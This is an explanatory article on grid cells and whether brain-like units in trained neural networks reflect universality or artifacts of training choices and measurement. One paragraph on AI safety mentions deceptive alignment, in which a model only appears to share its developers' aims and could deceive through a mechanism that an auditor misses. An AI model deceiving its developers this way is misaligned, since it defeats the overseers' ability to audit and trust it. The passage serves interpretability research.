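# Brain-like features in trained neural networks: testing whether they are universal or artifacts

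## Grid cells, trained networks and the idea of universality

A grid cell is a neuron in the mammalian brain that fires whenever the animal is at one of many places arranged in a repeating hexagonal pattern. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that feeds into the hippocampus, and most neuroscientists think they help an animal keep track of where it is. Artificial neural networks trained to track their own position sometimes develop units (artificial neurons) with a similar pattern of activity. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether this pattern comes from the task of tracking position or from other choices the programmers make.

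The dispute is a well-studied case of the general question of whether different networks that learn the same task develop the same internal mechanisms. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, use the term "universality" for the idea that they do.

### Grid cells and place cells

If an experimenter marks a rat's position each time a single grid cell fires, the marks form clumps at the corners of equilateral triangles that tile the floor. Each clump has six nearest neighbours, so researchers call this pattern either a hexagonal or a triangular lattice. Researchers first found grid cells in rodents and later, according to *Correlations and Functional Connections in a Population of Grid Cells*, in bats, monkeys and humans.

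In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) pick out four properties of grid cells that a theory should explain together. The most obvious is the hexagonal lattice. Three quantities describe the lattice: its spacing (the distance between neighbouring clumps), its orientation relative to the walls, and its phase (how far the whole pattern is shifted from a reference point).

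Grid cells are also grouped into modules. The second property is that cells in one module share a spacing and an orientation and differ only in phase, so their maps are shifted copies of one another that together cover the floor evenly. The third is that an animal has several modules, a handful in a rodent, whose spacings increase in steps. *An isomorphic mapping hypothesis of the grid representation* puts the spacings at about 30 cm at one end of the region and about 3 m at the other. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, give the ratio between successive spacings as 1.2 to 1.5.

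Finally, each module has a partner population of conjunctive cells in a neighbouring layer of the cortex. These cells also fire at the points of a lattice, but only while the animal faces a particular direction.

A module's pattern repeats, so moving one full spacing along either of two directions in the lattice returns the module's joint activity to where it began. That activity should therefore lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded many hundreds of grid cells at once and found that the joint activity of a single module does lie on a torus. Each cell kept its position on the torus when the animal changed surroundings and when it slept.

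Place cells, in the hippocampus, have much less regular maps. Each cell fires in one or a few apparently random places, and the firing fields vary in size. Across the population, the fields cluster around borders, landmarks and sites of reward. This irregularity matters for the network experiments because researchers often train networks to output the activity of idealised place cells, whose fields all have the same size and shape.

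### Path integration

Path integration means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements, as a navigator does using only speed, heading and time. If the activity pattern g(x) represents position x, then a step Δx must turn g(x) into g(x + Δx) for every x.

Dorrell and Whittington explain why a grid module suits this job by comparing it with simpler codes. If every position has its own cell, updating is easy because the active cell and the step together determine which cell comes next, but the number of cells limits the number of positions. Combinations of cells can label many more positions if each cell fires in several scattered places, but the circuit then has to learn, for every combination, which combination lies one step north.

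A grid module avoids that problem. Its cells are shifted copies of one another, so a step north from any of a given cell's firing locations activates the same next cell. Because the pattern repeats, one module leaves the position ambiguous, but several modules with different spacings can resolve it. On a line, for instance, three cells that repeat every three steps and four cells that repeat every four steps can together distinguish twelve positions. This takes seven cells, compared with twelve for a code with one cell per position.

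Conjunctive cells could carry out the shift. In hand-built models called continuous attractor networks, a bump of activity can rest anywhere in a module and slide smoothly to neighbouring positions. Each grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same map, and these excite the grid cell whose map lies a little further along their preferred heading. When the animal runs east, the east-preferring conjunctive cells are the most active and push the bump east. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections estimated from recorded spikes follow this shifted pattern. They also cite an experiment in which removing one type of receptor disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact.

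Such evidence concerns what grid cells do in the brain. It doesn't show whether any system that learns path integration will develop grid cells, which is the question the network experiments address.

### The standard experiment

Most of the network studies share a design, and *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* (Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues, 2023) fully specifies one version. A program simulates an animal walking at random in a square box, 2.2 m on a side, and records its position and velocity at each time step. Each walk in this version lasts 20 steps.

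The velocities go into a recurrent network, that is, one whose state at each moment depends on its state the moment before. The network receives the starting position once and after that only velocity. Schøyen and colleagues use 4,096 recurrent units with the update rule

gₜ = ReLU(W gₜ₋₁ + V vₜ)

where gₜ lists the activities of all the units at time t, vₜ is the velocity, and W and V are weights that training adjusts. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so no unit can have negative activity, just as no neuron can fire fewer than zero times a second.

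At every step the network has to output an encoding of its current position. The programmer chooses this encoding, called the readout target. The simplest target is a pair of coordinates. Many studies instead use several hundred output units, each with a preferred spot in the box, and set each unit's correct activity by the animal's distance from that spot. With a Gaussian target, activity falls with distance along a bell curve. A difference-of-Gaussians (DoG) target subtracts a wide bell curve from a narrow one, which leaves a central bump with a ring of inhibition around it.

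Schøyen and colleagues use a similar target, the difference of softmaxes (DoS). They compute the bumps of all 512 output units at two widths, 12 cm and 24 cm, and scale each set to sum to one across the units. Then they subtract the wide set from the narrow one, and shift and rescale the result so that it is positive everywhere. Researchers often call such output units place cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete object that real place cells vary in the size and number of their fields and have no inhibitory surround.

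Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch between the output and the target. Schøyen and colleagues also penalise large recurrent weights and train on 100,000 batches of 200 walks for each simulated environment. The programmer never specifies a map for any individual recurrent unit.

To check for grid cells, the experimenter runs the trained network along walks that cover the whole box, divides the floor into small bins and averages each recurrent unit's activity in each bin. (Papers often call these units hidden units because they sit between input and output.) This gives a rate map for each unit, which the experimenter can compare with the rate map of a recorded neuron. A separate test decodes the network's estimate of its position; Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete count an average error below 10 cm as success. Each run therefore shows how well the network tracks position and whether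 any of its units look like grid cells, and a network can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### The grid score

Judging thousands of rate maps by eye is slow and subjective, so researchers use a number, the grid score. The calculation starts from the map's autocorrelogram, a picture of how well the map matches itself after a slide of each possible distance and direction. For a hexagonal lattice this picture has six peaks in a ring around the centre. The program then rotates it. A hexagonal pattern lines up with itself after a turn of 60° or 120° and misses at 30°, 90° and 150°, and one common formula exploits the difference:

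grid score = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

Here r₆₀ is the correlation between the autocorrelogram and a copy rotated by 60°, and the terms for the other angles are defined the same way. Some versions use averages instead of the minimum and maximum. Correlations lie between −1 and 1, so the score cannot exceed 2. A similar score based on 90° rotations detects square lattices.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete set their grid score threshold at 0.8 and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit passed. They treat the resulting count as an upper bound because the score mostly measures rotational symmetry, so a map with a triangular shape and no repeating pattern can score high. The score is also computed for each unit separately. A high score is therefore some evidence of a hexagonal lattice, but it doesn't show whether the units form modules of shifted copies,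 whether there are several modules, or whether any units resemble conjunctive cells.

### Features, circuits and universality

Machine-learning researchers were comparing separately trained networks before the grid-cell dispute began. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting points. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The team then recorded each unit's responses to a large set of images and, for every unit in one network, looked for the unit in another whose responses correlated best with its own.

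In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Some features recurred from network to network, while others had no single counterpart in another network. Part of the mismatch may arise because networks use different numbers of units to represent the same things. Li and colleagues suggest, for example, that one network might use six units to cover a range of faces that another covers with five.

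*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) supplied much of the vocabulary that interpretability researchers now use. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle, that is represented by a unit or by a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of units). A circuit is a set of connected features that carries out an identifiable computation, as when wheel and window detectors feed a car detector. Universality is the paper's conjecture that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

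They had seen curve detectors in several image networks of different design, but called this evidence anecdotal. They did not think correlated responses were enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same images. They wanted researchers to characterise a feature in each network and then show that the same structure of weights connects it to other features. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah was bolder, saying of a network with a different architecture that "it's literally learning the same weights, connecting the same neurons together".

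Researchers distinguish strong from weak universality in different ways. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, base the distinction on what models share. Universality is strong if they share internal representations and weak if they share algorithms or recurring patterns of computation. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, follow an earlier review and base it on how widely models share features. In the strong form all models converge on the same fundamental primitives, while in the weak form features depend on task, data and architecture, and models under similar constraints learn similar features. If two networks of the same design, trained on the same data, learned identical features, this would be evidence of strong universality over a narrow range of networks by the first definition, but would fit the weak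 form by the second.

Classifying universality claims by what is shared is more useful for comparing networks with brains. Strong universality means that different networks learn the same features and circuits, while weak universality means that they share a general algorithm or principle but differ in the details. Either claim also needs a stated scope: runs that differ only in their random initialization, networks with different architectures, or networks and animals. For path integration, a strong claim would be that networks and brains both use grid cells. A weak claim would be that both move a bump of activity around a closed surface, however their individual units respond.

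The difference matters for AI safety. Barez and colleagues argue that safety methods based on behaviour alone are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Many researchers hope to catch such failures by examining a model's internal mechanisms, but this takes a lot of work and developers often replace their models. If strong universality holds, much of what an auditor learned from one model would apply to its successor. Barez and colleagues warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others. An auditor might look in the new model for the deception circuit found in the old one, fail to find it, and wrongly pass a model that deceives through a different mechanism.

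Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Some studies already depend on whether universality holds. Ronge and colleagues wanted to test what Anthropic had reported about features inside its model Claude 3.0 Sonnet, but they had no access to that model's internals. They ran their tests on Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, and had to assume that similar features form in both models.

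### What counts as an artifact

An artifact is a feature that appears because of the measuring method, or because of choices unrelated to the task that supposedly explains it. A check for one of these causes can miss the other.

A measuring method can detect a feature that the network has not learned. For example, a map can be made by assigning a random number to each bin of a small box, smoothing the numbers until only broad patches remain, and setting negative values to zero. A few of those patches will sometimes form a roughly hexagonal pattern by chance, which can give the map a fairly high grid score. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, therefore score filtered noise like this alongside the units of trained networks. Such a comparison is called a null model, and it shows how often a feature appears without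 the proposed cause. An untrained network can also serve as a null model.

Training choices, by contrast, can produce a real feature. A unit may have a perfectly hexagonal map, and the rest of the network may even rely on it, but the map may still result from a training choice rather than from path integration. That choice could be the shape of the readout target, a hyperparameter (a setting fixed before training, such as the target's width or the learning rate), or the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). Comparing the map with filtered noise won't reveal this, because the pattern is real. The experimenter has to vary the training choice while keeping the task the same. If networks with a different target track position just as well but develop no grid-like units, the task alone did not produce those units in the original network.

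It takes some argument to show that a design choice is unrelated to the task or to the brain. Programmers choose to rule out negative activity in a network, but real neurons can't have negative firing rates, so a lattice that depends on this rule might still tell us something about animals. An inhibitory surround in the target is harder to defend if real place cells have none. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, find both ingredients essential and present the result as explaining why path-integrating networks develop hexagonal grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues reply that the lattice comes from the choice of target, and that the theory describes the target's structure and omits path integration.

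## Resemblance between network units and brain cells

In 2018 two groups reported that networks trained on path integration developed units resembling grid cells. Their networks differed in size, inputs and readout target, and developed different lattices.

### Square lattices in a small network

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network with only 100 recurrent units. At each of 500 time steps, the network received a simulated animal's speed and heading. Two output units were trained to produce the animal's x and y coordinates, so the training target contained no place cells. Units could have negative or positive activity.

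Besides reducing the error in position, training penalised large input and output weights and the squared activity of every unit. Cueva and Wei call the activity penalty a metabolic cost, after the energy that neurons use to fire. They also added random noise to each unit and often set the speed input to zero, for instance 90% of the time, so that the network had to hold a position in memory despite the noise.

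The trained network tracked position accurately, and some of its units had several firing fields arranged on a lattice. In a square arena the lattice was usually rectangular, while in triangular and hexagonal arenas it was closer to triangular. Other units were active in parallel bands or along one wall, like border cells in the entorhinal cortex. Most of the rest had stable but irregular maps. Cueva and Wei sorted the maps by eye and printed every unit's map, but they gave no grid scores or count of grid-like units.

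Grid cells in rats form hexagonal lattices even in square boxes, so the network's square lattices did not match them. Cueva and Wei answered that laboratory rats have presumably lived in enclosures of various shapes, whereas their network had been trained in only one. They proposed raising rats in a single square enclosure to see whether a square lattice would form. They also acknowledged that their lattices repeated only a few times across the arena and did not come in several spacings. The network's connections, they added, did not resemble those of a hand-built attractor network.

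They saw another parallel in the order of development. Border-like units appeared early in training and grid-like units late. In rats, border cells are present about two weeks after birth, and grid cells mature at about four weeks. Newer recordings weaken this comparison. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) reports that groups of entorhinal cells in rat pups already have toroidal activity ten days after birth, before the pups open their eyes or explore. The pups' cells therefore had the basic organisation of a grid module before any experience of navigation, whereas the network's lattices formed through training on it. The timing observed in rats may partly reflect when experimenters can first measure a rate map, which requires the animal to walk around.

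Cueva and Wei's networks developed grid-like units only when training included both noise and a metabolic penalty. Their study, the first to report grid-like units in a path-integrating network, therefore provided evidence that the task alone was not enough to produce them.

### Grid-like units in a layer under dropout

The second report, *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* by Banino, Barry and colleagues, came from the AI company DeepMind and appeared in *Nature* in May 2018. In its network, a recurrent layer of 128 LSTM units, which have a built-in memory that helps them keep information over many steps, received the simulated rat's speed and rate of turning. This layer fed a linear layer of 512 units, each of which computed a weighted sum of the recurrent units' activity. The linear layer drove output units that stood for place cells and head-direction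 cells (cells that fire when an animal faces a particular way). The place-cell targets were Gaussian bumps, scaled to sum to one across the population, with no inhibitory surround.

During training, a procedure called dropout silenced a random half of the linear layer's units at every time step, so the outputs could not depend on any single unit. Banino and colleagues compare dropout to the noise in neural systems.

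In a 2.2 m × 2.2 m box, the trained network's estimate of its position was off by an average of 16 cm after 15 seconds, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. In the linear layer, 129 of the 512 units (25.2%) passed the test for grid-like maps. Another test picked out 10.2% of the units as resembling head-direction cells, and 8.7% resembled border cells. The spacings of the grid-like units fell into three clusters, centred on 47, 70 and 106 cm. The ratio between successive spacings is about 1.5, which is within the range reported for rodents.

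Banino and colleagues then retrained the network 100 times with different seeds. Grid-like units appeared every time and made up 23% of the layer on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. They concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

Calling this network's grid-like units "generic" is hard to justify. Banino and colleagues reported that the units did not appear when they trained the network without dropout. The 100 retrainings changed only the seed, so they show that the result did not depend on a particular seed, but not whether it would hold with a different learning rate or readout target.

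The units' position in the network is also a problem. Sorscher and colleagues point out that grid cells in the cortex are connected to one another, whereas units in the linear layer are not. Without such connections, the linear layer could not work as a continuous attractor network. The recurrent layer tracks position, and each linear unit only combines the maps of the 128 recurrent units.

The larger aim of the DeepMind study was to test whether grid cells help an animal head straight for a goal. Banino and colleagues placed the network inside an agent that learned from rewards to find goals in virtual mazes. When the agent reached a goal, it stored the linear layer's activity, and it later used both the stored pattern and the current one to find its way back. When the researchers replaced the stored pattern with one from another location, the agent went directly to that location and circled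 there. They also silenced the quarter of the stored pattern's units with the highest grid scores. The agent then scored 126.1 on average, compared with 152.5 when they silenced a random quarter that excluded the strongly directional units.

These tests show that the agent used the linear layer's activity to navigate. They support a role for grid cells in particular only if the high-scoring units had hexagonal lattices.

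The first reactions were enthusiastic. Kwon's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain* reported the next day that Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of grid cells, had told *Nature* that the paper "came out of the blue, like a shot". DeepMind's announcement, *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Kumaran and colleagues, 2018), called the result "a striking convergence" with activity in foraging mammals. Five days later, the team added a note recommending Cueva and Wei's paper and explaining that its lattices followed the shape of the enclosure, while DeepMind's units were hexagonal in both square and circular arenas.

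The note gave too little attention to a difference between the two networks. Both learned path integration in a square box, but one developed square lattices and the other developed maps that passed as hexagonal. The shared task could not explain this difference, so it must have come from the networks' design or from how the researchers trained and measured them.

### Filtered noise as a null model

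Banino and colleagues had used their own null model to decide which units were grid-like. They scattered the firing fields in each unit's rate map at random over the box, keeping each field's local shape, and recomputed the grid score. Repeating this gave a range of scores that the unit might reach by chance. The 95th percentile of these scores, averaged over units, was 0.37, and they counted any unit above that as grid-like. About 5% of scattered maps should pass such a threshold, or roughly 26 in a layer of 512, so the 129 units that passed look like a large excess.

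Sorscher and colleagues compared Banino's units with maps of low-pass filtered noise and found that the units did not have higher grid scores. Even the 25 highest-scoring units looked much less regular than recorded grid cells.

Sorscher and colleagues built their noise maps from ripples, which has the same effect as smoothing random numbers. Any map can be written as a sum of ripples, each with its own direction and distance between crests. The program gives every ripple a random strength, drawn from a bell curve, and discards all ripples with crests less than 16 pixels apart. It adds up the rest and cuts out a square of 40 by 40 pixels, so the finest remaining ripple repeats two and a half times across the map.

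Such maps are random but have some structure. They contain many more fine ripples than coarse ones, so ripples near the 16-pixel limit dominate the sum and give the bright patches a typical size and spacing. A small box holds only a few patches, and the grid score can be high when these happen to be evenly spaced. Scattering the fields independently, as Banino and colleagues did, tends to destroy this even spacing, which probably explains why their null model gave a lower grid-score threshold than filtered noise.

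Suppose, using an invented rate for illustration, that 1% of smooth random maps pass an experimenter's threshold for grid cells. A recurrent layer of 4,096 units, as in the standard experiment, would then contain about 41 false grid cells (0.01 × 4,096 ≈ 41) even if every unit had only a random map. If the units were independent, the count would usually lie between 28 and 54. Finding 45 passing units would therefore be no evidence of grid cells, though finding 200 would need further explanation.

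A paper that printed the 25 highest-scoring maps from this imaginary layer would show 25 false grid cells. A rule that counts a network as successful if a single unit passes would accept practically every such network. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, the threshold could let through only about one noise map in 80,000.

It is therefore more informative to compare the whole distribution of scores with the distribution for similarly smooth noise. In the networks that Sorscher and colleagues trained with an inhibitory surround and no negative activity, the scores shifted well above those of noise, so chance can't explain the lattices.

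Properties of a whole population are also harder to match by chance. Sorscher and colleagues ran their search for a torus on noise maps and found none. Unrelated maps do not together form a torus, even if each happens to look hexagonal.

Testing a network outside its training conditions can reveal a further difference from brain cells. Sorscher and colleagues removed a wall of the simulated box and let the animal walk past the wall's former position. The hidden units of Banino's network usually stayed at the values they had at the boundary, whereas biological grid cells keep firing in a way that depends on position. A rate map made inside the original box could not have shown this difference.

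### Spatial units in networks that never navigate

Filtered noise shows what a smooth map can look like by chance, but not what a complex network might produce without learning to navigate. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, tested this with networks built for object recognition. They moved a simulated agent around a square area inside a virtual laboratory and collected 24 views at each of 289 locations. They fed the views one at a time to several image networks, including VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, and vision transformers, which have a quite different architecture. The networks received no velocity signal and had no memory of earlier views. The researchers tested both trained and randomly weighted versions.

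They then classified the units by criteria from neuroscience, using Banino and colleagues' criteria for border and head-direction cells. Many units in VGG-16 qualified as place, border or head-direction cells, and most qualified as more than one type. Untrained networks contained such units too. A linear decoder (a fitted weighted sum of unit activities) could also estimate the agent's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall much better than chance, even from networks with random weights.

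To test whether decoding spatial information depended on the spatial units, Luo and colleagues removed the units that best fitted each cell type and fitted a new decoder to the rest. The decoding error hardly changed, even when they removed a large share of the units, and removing random units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder increased the error more, though some spatial information remained. They concluded that "spatial" cell types are inevitable in complex networks and unnecessary for spatial cognition.

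The journal *eLife* judged the findings of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. In the published reviews, one reviewer noted that the analysis left out grid cells, the best-known case. Another objected that the units were much more weakly tuned than cells in the brain. Most location-selective units also depended on heading, and some "border cells" looked like detectors for a wall seen from a particular angle. In a real animal, border cells can keep firing when the wall's appearance changes.

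The same reviewer argued more generally that a null model does not explain away the brain's cells unless someone shows that the recorded cells do no better than the model. Luo and colleagues had not made that comparison. They replied that they had never meant their networks as models of the brain, and that they wanted claims about new cell types to be tested against networks with no spatial purpose.

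Their results support that narrower aim, showing that common criteria for place, border and head-direction cells are loose enough for units in an image classifier to meet. They are much weaker evidence that such cells are unnecessary. If a new decoder works without certain units, the remaining units must carry similar information, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a system that had learned to rely on the removed ones. The reviewer suggested having a network navigate and then silencing its tuned units.

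### Number and face units without training

Researchers have found other brain-like units in networks with random weights, but have not always treated them as a reason for doubt. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, started from AlexNet, an image classifier, and randomly shuffled the weights of the filters in each convolutional layer. Shuffling keeps the weight values but destroys the arrangement that training gave them. They then showed the network patterns of 1 to 30 dots and found units that responded selectively to particular numbers. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* cites a similar experiment in which units of a randomly initialised network responded selectively to faces.

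Jang and colleagues suggest that the shuffled network may help explain where an innate number sense comes from. Some neurons in monkeys untrained in number tasks already respond to particular numbers, and newborn animals of several species can estimate how many items they see. A layered visual system could be the source of these abilities if it produces number-selective units without learning. Luo and colleagues use the same type of result to argue that a cell's selectivity is weak evidence of its purpose. These readings are compatible, because a selective response could arise without training and later become useful. But under either reading, researchers cannot credit training on a task with producing the units.

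An untrained network can have number-selective units, as brains do, but differ from brains in how the units' preferred numbers are distributed. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also reports such units in an untrained network, about a third of them tuned to an empty image. Their preferred numbers clustered at the two ends of the range, while those of real neurons cover the middle more evenly. The untrained units' responses also varied more than those of units in a network trained to recognise objects.

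Even when number-selective units exist before a network learns about number, later learning may not build on them. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, researchers trained a network to recognise objects and then taught it to match quantities with number symbols. The second stage completely reorganised the number responses, and the number-selective units from object training were not critical to the new representations. If researchers had examined the network only before number training, those units would have looked like the natural basis for learning numbers.

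Random networks have since also become a common control in interpretability. For example, researchers have applied sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, to language models with random weights.

### High-low frequency detectors

In the examples so far, neuroscientists knew about the cells before modellers looked for matching units, but high-low frequency detectors were found in artificial networks first. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Each unit responds when one side of its patch of the image contains fine detail and the other contains only smooth or blurred variation. This difference can mark the edge of an object, for example when the object is in focus and the background is blurred. Schubert and colleagues also found similar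 units in image networks with other architectures, and traced the weights connecting the units to detectors for fine and coarse patterns in the previous layer.

Two years later, *Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar property in mice. The researchers recorded neurons while mice viewed images, then trained a network to predict the responses. They used the network to generate a set of images for each neuron that differed from one another but should all excite that neuron strongly. They then showed the images to the mice to confirm that the neurons responded as predicted.

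For some neurons, the images had two regions, one that had to contain a fixed pattern and another that could contain a texture whose exact position didn't matter. In natural images that excited these neurons, the division between the regions tended to line up with object boundaries where one side had finer detail than the other.

Ding and colleagues were not looking specifically for high-low frequency detectors, and the neurons they found match only partly. A high-low frequency detector is defined by how fine the detail is on each side, while they defined the mouse neurons by which parts of an image could change without reducing the response. They also did not establish that the mouse neurons receive inputs arranged like those in InceptionV1. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for a weak form of universality, in which mice and networks both use changes in texture to find boundaries,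 than for a shared circuit.

This resemblance is more convincing than the grid-cell one in one respect, because nobody could have adjusted InceptionV1 in 2014 to match mouse neurons that Ding and colleagues described nine years later. In 2018, by contrast, researchers already knew what grid cells looked like, so they could adjust noise, penalties or dropout until a network's maps looked right. Readers of the papers could not tell how many other settings had failed.

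Finding a resemblance in this order still doesn't show what caused it. The mouse and the classifier may share a feature because they both process natural images, because the feature helps with many visual tasks, or because many layered networks produce it easily. The cause is similarly uncertain for the grid cells in the 2018 studies. Those studies showed that training can produce periodic maps without anyone specifying a map for each unit, which gave researchers reason to examine path integration as a possible cause. To test this, they had to work out what each part of the training contributed.

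## Theory: why some training targets produce lattices

A theory of how lattices can arise in a trained model predates the 2018 reports. Dordek, Soudry and colleagues obtained hexagonal lattices from a model that received no velocity signal in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (2016). Sorscher, Mel and colleagues applied similar mathematics to path-integrating networks in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), and Sorscher and colleagues developed the theory further in 2023. It predicts which readout targets produce square, irregular or hexagonal maps.

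### Lattices without path integration

In the model of Dordek and colleagues, 625 simulated place cells feed a single output unit while a simulated animal wanders around a square arena. A learning rule strengthens a connection when the place cell and the output unit are active together, and keeps the weights from growing without limit. The weights converge to the first principal component of the inputs, the weighted combination whose activity varies most. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the general method for finding such combinations.

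When the weights could be positive or negative, the output unit usually developed a square lattice. Most real connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory, and when the model was made to match this by setting every negative weight to zero, the lattices became hexagonal. Averaged over about 1,500 runs, this change raised the grid score from 0.30 to 1.07 and lowered a similar score for square lattices from 0.73 to 0.07.

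The inputs also had to average zero over time or space. Ordinary Gaussian bumps, which are positive everywhere, produced no hexagonal lattices. Bumps with an inhibitory surround did, and so did inputs that gave the change in each place cell's activity over time. The spacing of the lattice grew in proportion to the width of the place fields, at about 7.5 times that width.

Signals in this model run from place cells to a grid cell. In the path-integrating networks, they run the other way, from recurrent units to outputs that represent place cells. Sorscher and colleagues showed that both arrangements involve the same optimisation problem.

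### The position-encoding problem

We divide the floor of the box into small bins. Let P be a table of the readout target, with one row for each bin and one column for each output unit. Let g be the rate map of one recurrent unit, written as a list of its activity in every bin and scaled so that the squares sum to one (gᵀg = 1).

If this were the network's only recurrent unit, each output could only be a multiple of g. The best multiples are the entries of gᵀP, so the closest the network can come to the target is g gᵀP. The position-encoding problem is to choose the map that leaves the smallest error:

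minimise ‖P − g gᵀP‖² + N(g), subject to gᵀg = 1

The double bars with the square mean the sum of all squared entries, and N(g) is a penalty on negative activity. Without the penalty, multiplying out the error gives

‖P − g gᵀP‖² = ‖P‖² − gᵀCg, where C = PPᵀ

The target fixes ‖P‖², so the best map maximizes gᵀCg, where C is the target's spatial correlation matrix. The entry of C for two bins is large when the same output units should be active in both, and negative when units that should be active in one should be inhibited in the other.

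An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The map g that maximises gᵀCg is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. Finding this map is again PCA, applied to the readout target.

Gradient descent on this problem changes the map according to dg/dt = Cg − λg, where λ keeps the map at its fixed size. Bins with similar targets raise each other's activity, and bins with opposed targets lower it. Each eigenvector grows at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so the one with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates. Physicists use equations of this type to explain how regular patterns grow from a nearly uniform state.

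### Plane waves and the ring of frequencies

Suppose the output units all have bumps of the same shape, spread evenly over the floor. The correlation between two bins then depends only on the displacement between them. This property, called translation invariance, determines what the eigenvectors look like.

A plane wave is a map of parallel stripes whose activity rises and falls smoothly. Its wavevector k is an arrow pointing across the stripes, with length 2π divided by the wavelength. This length is the wave's spatial frequency, in radians per metre. Written as a complex exponential, the wave passes through C like this:

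Σₓ′ C(x − x′) exp(ik·x′) = [Σ_d C(d) exp(−ik·d)] exp(ik·x)

The sum in brackets does not depend on x, so applying C to a plane wave only multiplies it by a constant. Plane waves are therefore eigenvectors of C, with that constant as the eigenvalue. Up to a fixed factor, the eigenvalue equals |p̂(k)|², where p̂ is the Fourier transform of one output unit's bump. The transform gives the amount of each wave needed to build the bump, and its squared magnitude is the power at that frequency. The best map is therefore the wave with the most power in the target.

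If the bumps are also round, rotating a wave doesn't change its power. All waves with the best wavelength therefore have the same power, whatever their direction, and their wavevectors form a ring around zero frequency.

The ring's radius depends on the shape of the bump. A Gaussian bump has a Gaussian spectrum, which peaks at zero frequency. A wave of zero frequency has the same activity everywhere, so the ring shrinks to a point and there is no lattice. An inhibitory surround cancels most of the bump's power at low frequencies. The bump also has little power at very high frequencies because it is smooth, so the power peaks in between and the ring has a nonzero radius.

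The ring determines the pattern's wavelength but doesn't require the pattern to be a lattice. All patterns whose wavevectors lie on the ring reduce the error equally, whether they consist of a single set of stripes, two sets crossing at right angles, or a disordered mix of twenty waves.

### Why non-negative activity favours hexagons

The penalty on negative activity breaks this tie. Sorscher and colleagues approximate it by the first few terms of a power series, summed over all bins:

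N(g) ≈ n₀ + n₁g + n₂g² + n₃g³

The first term is a constant, the second affects only the map's average level, and the condition gᵀg = 1 fixes the third, so the cubic term determines which map is best. For a penalty such as exp(−g), which rises steeply as activity becomes negative, n₃ is negative, so the best map has the largest sum of cubes.

Cubing a sum of waves produces products of three waves. Each product averages to zero over the floor unless its three wavevectors add up to zero. (Each wave of real activity counts as two wavevectors, k and −k.) On the ring, all wavevectors have the same length, so three of them add up to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle. The stripes of the three waves then cross at 60°, and when their crests coincide, the waves add up to a hexagonal lattice.

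The depth of the troughs gives a more intuitive reason. When each map has a mean square of one, a single wave dips to −1.41, and two equal waves at right angles dip to −2. Three equal waves at 60° form a hexagonal lattice, which peaks at 2.45 but dips only to −1.22. The lattice has tall, isolated peaks and broad, shallow troughs, so it can carry the same amount of variation with less negative activity.

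Three wavevectors can also add up to zero in a stripe pattern, which combines a wave with one of half its wavelength (k + k − 2k = 0). Direct calculation gives this pattern a cubic score of 1.63 when the longer wave is √2 times as strong as the shorter one. Sorscher and colleagues give 1.63 for the triangle but at most 1.5 for stripes, which is the score for two waves of equal strength. Stripes are ruled out because the shorter wave has twice the ring's frequency, so it lies off the ring and has a smaller eigenvalue.

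Non-negativity is one of many constraints with this effect. Without a penalty, a map g and its negative −g are equally good, and the cubic term appears whenever something makes them unequal. Tanh, which many networks use to limit their units' activity, treats positive and negative values symmetrically, so g and −g remain equally good. ReLU makes them unequal, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a tanh shifted slightly to one side would too, even though it still allows negative activity.

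### When maps are square or irregular

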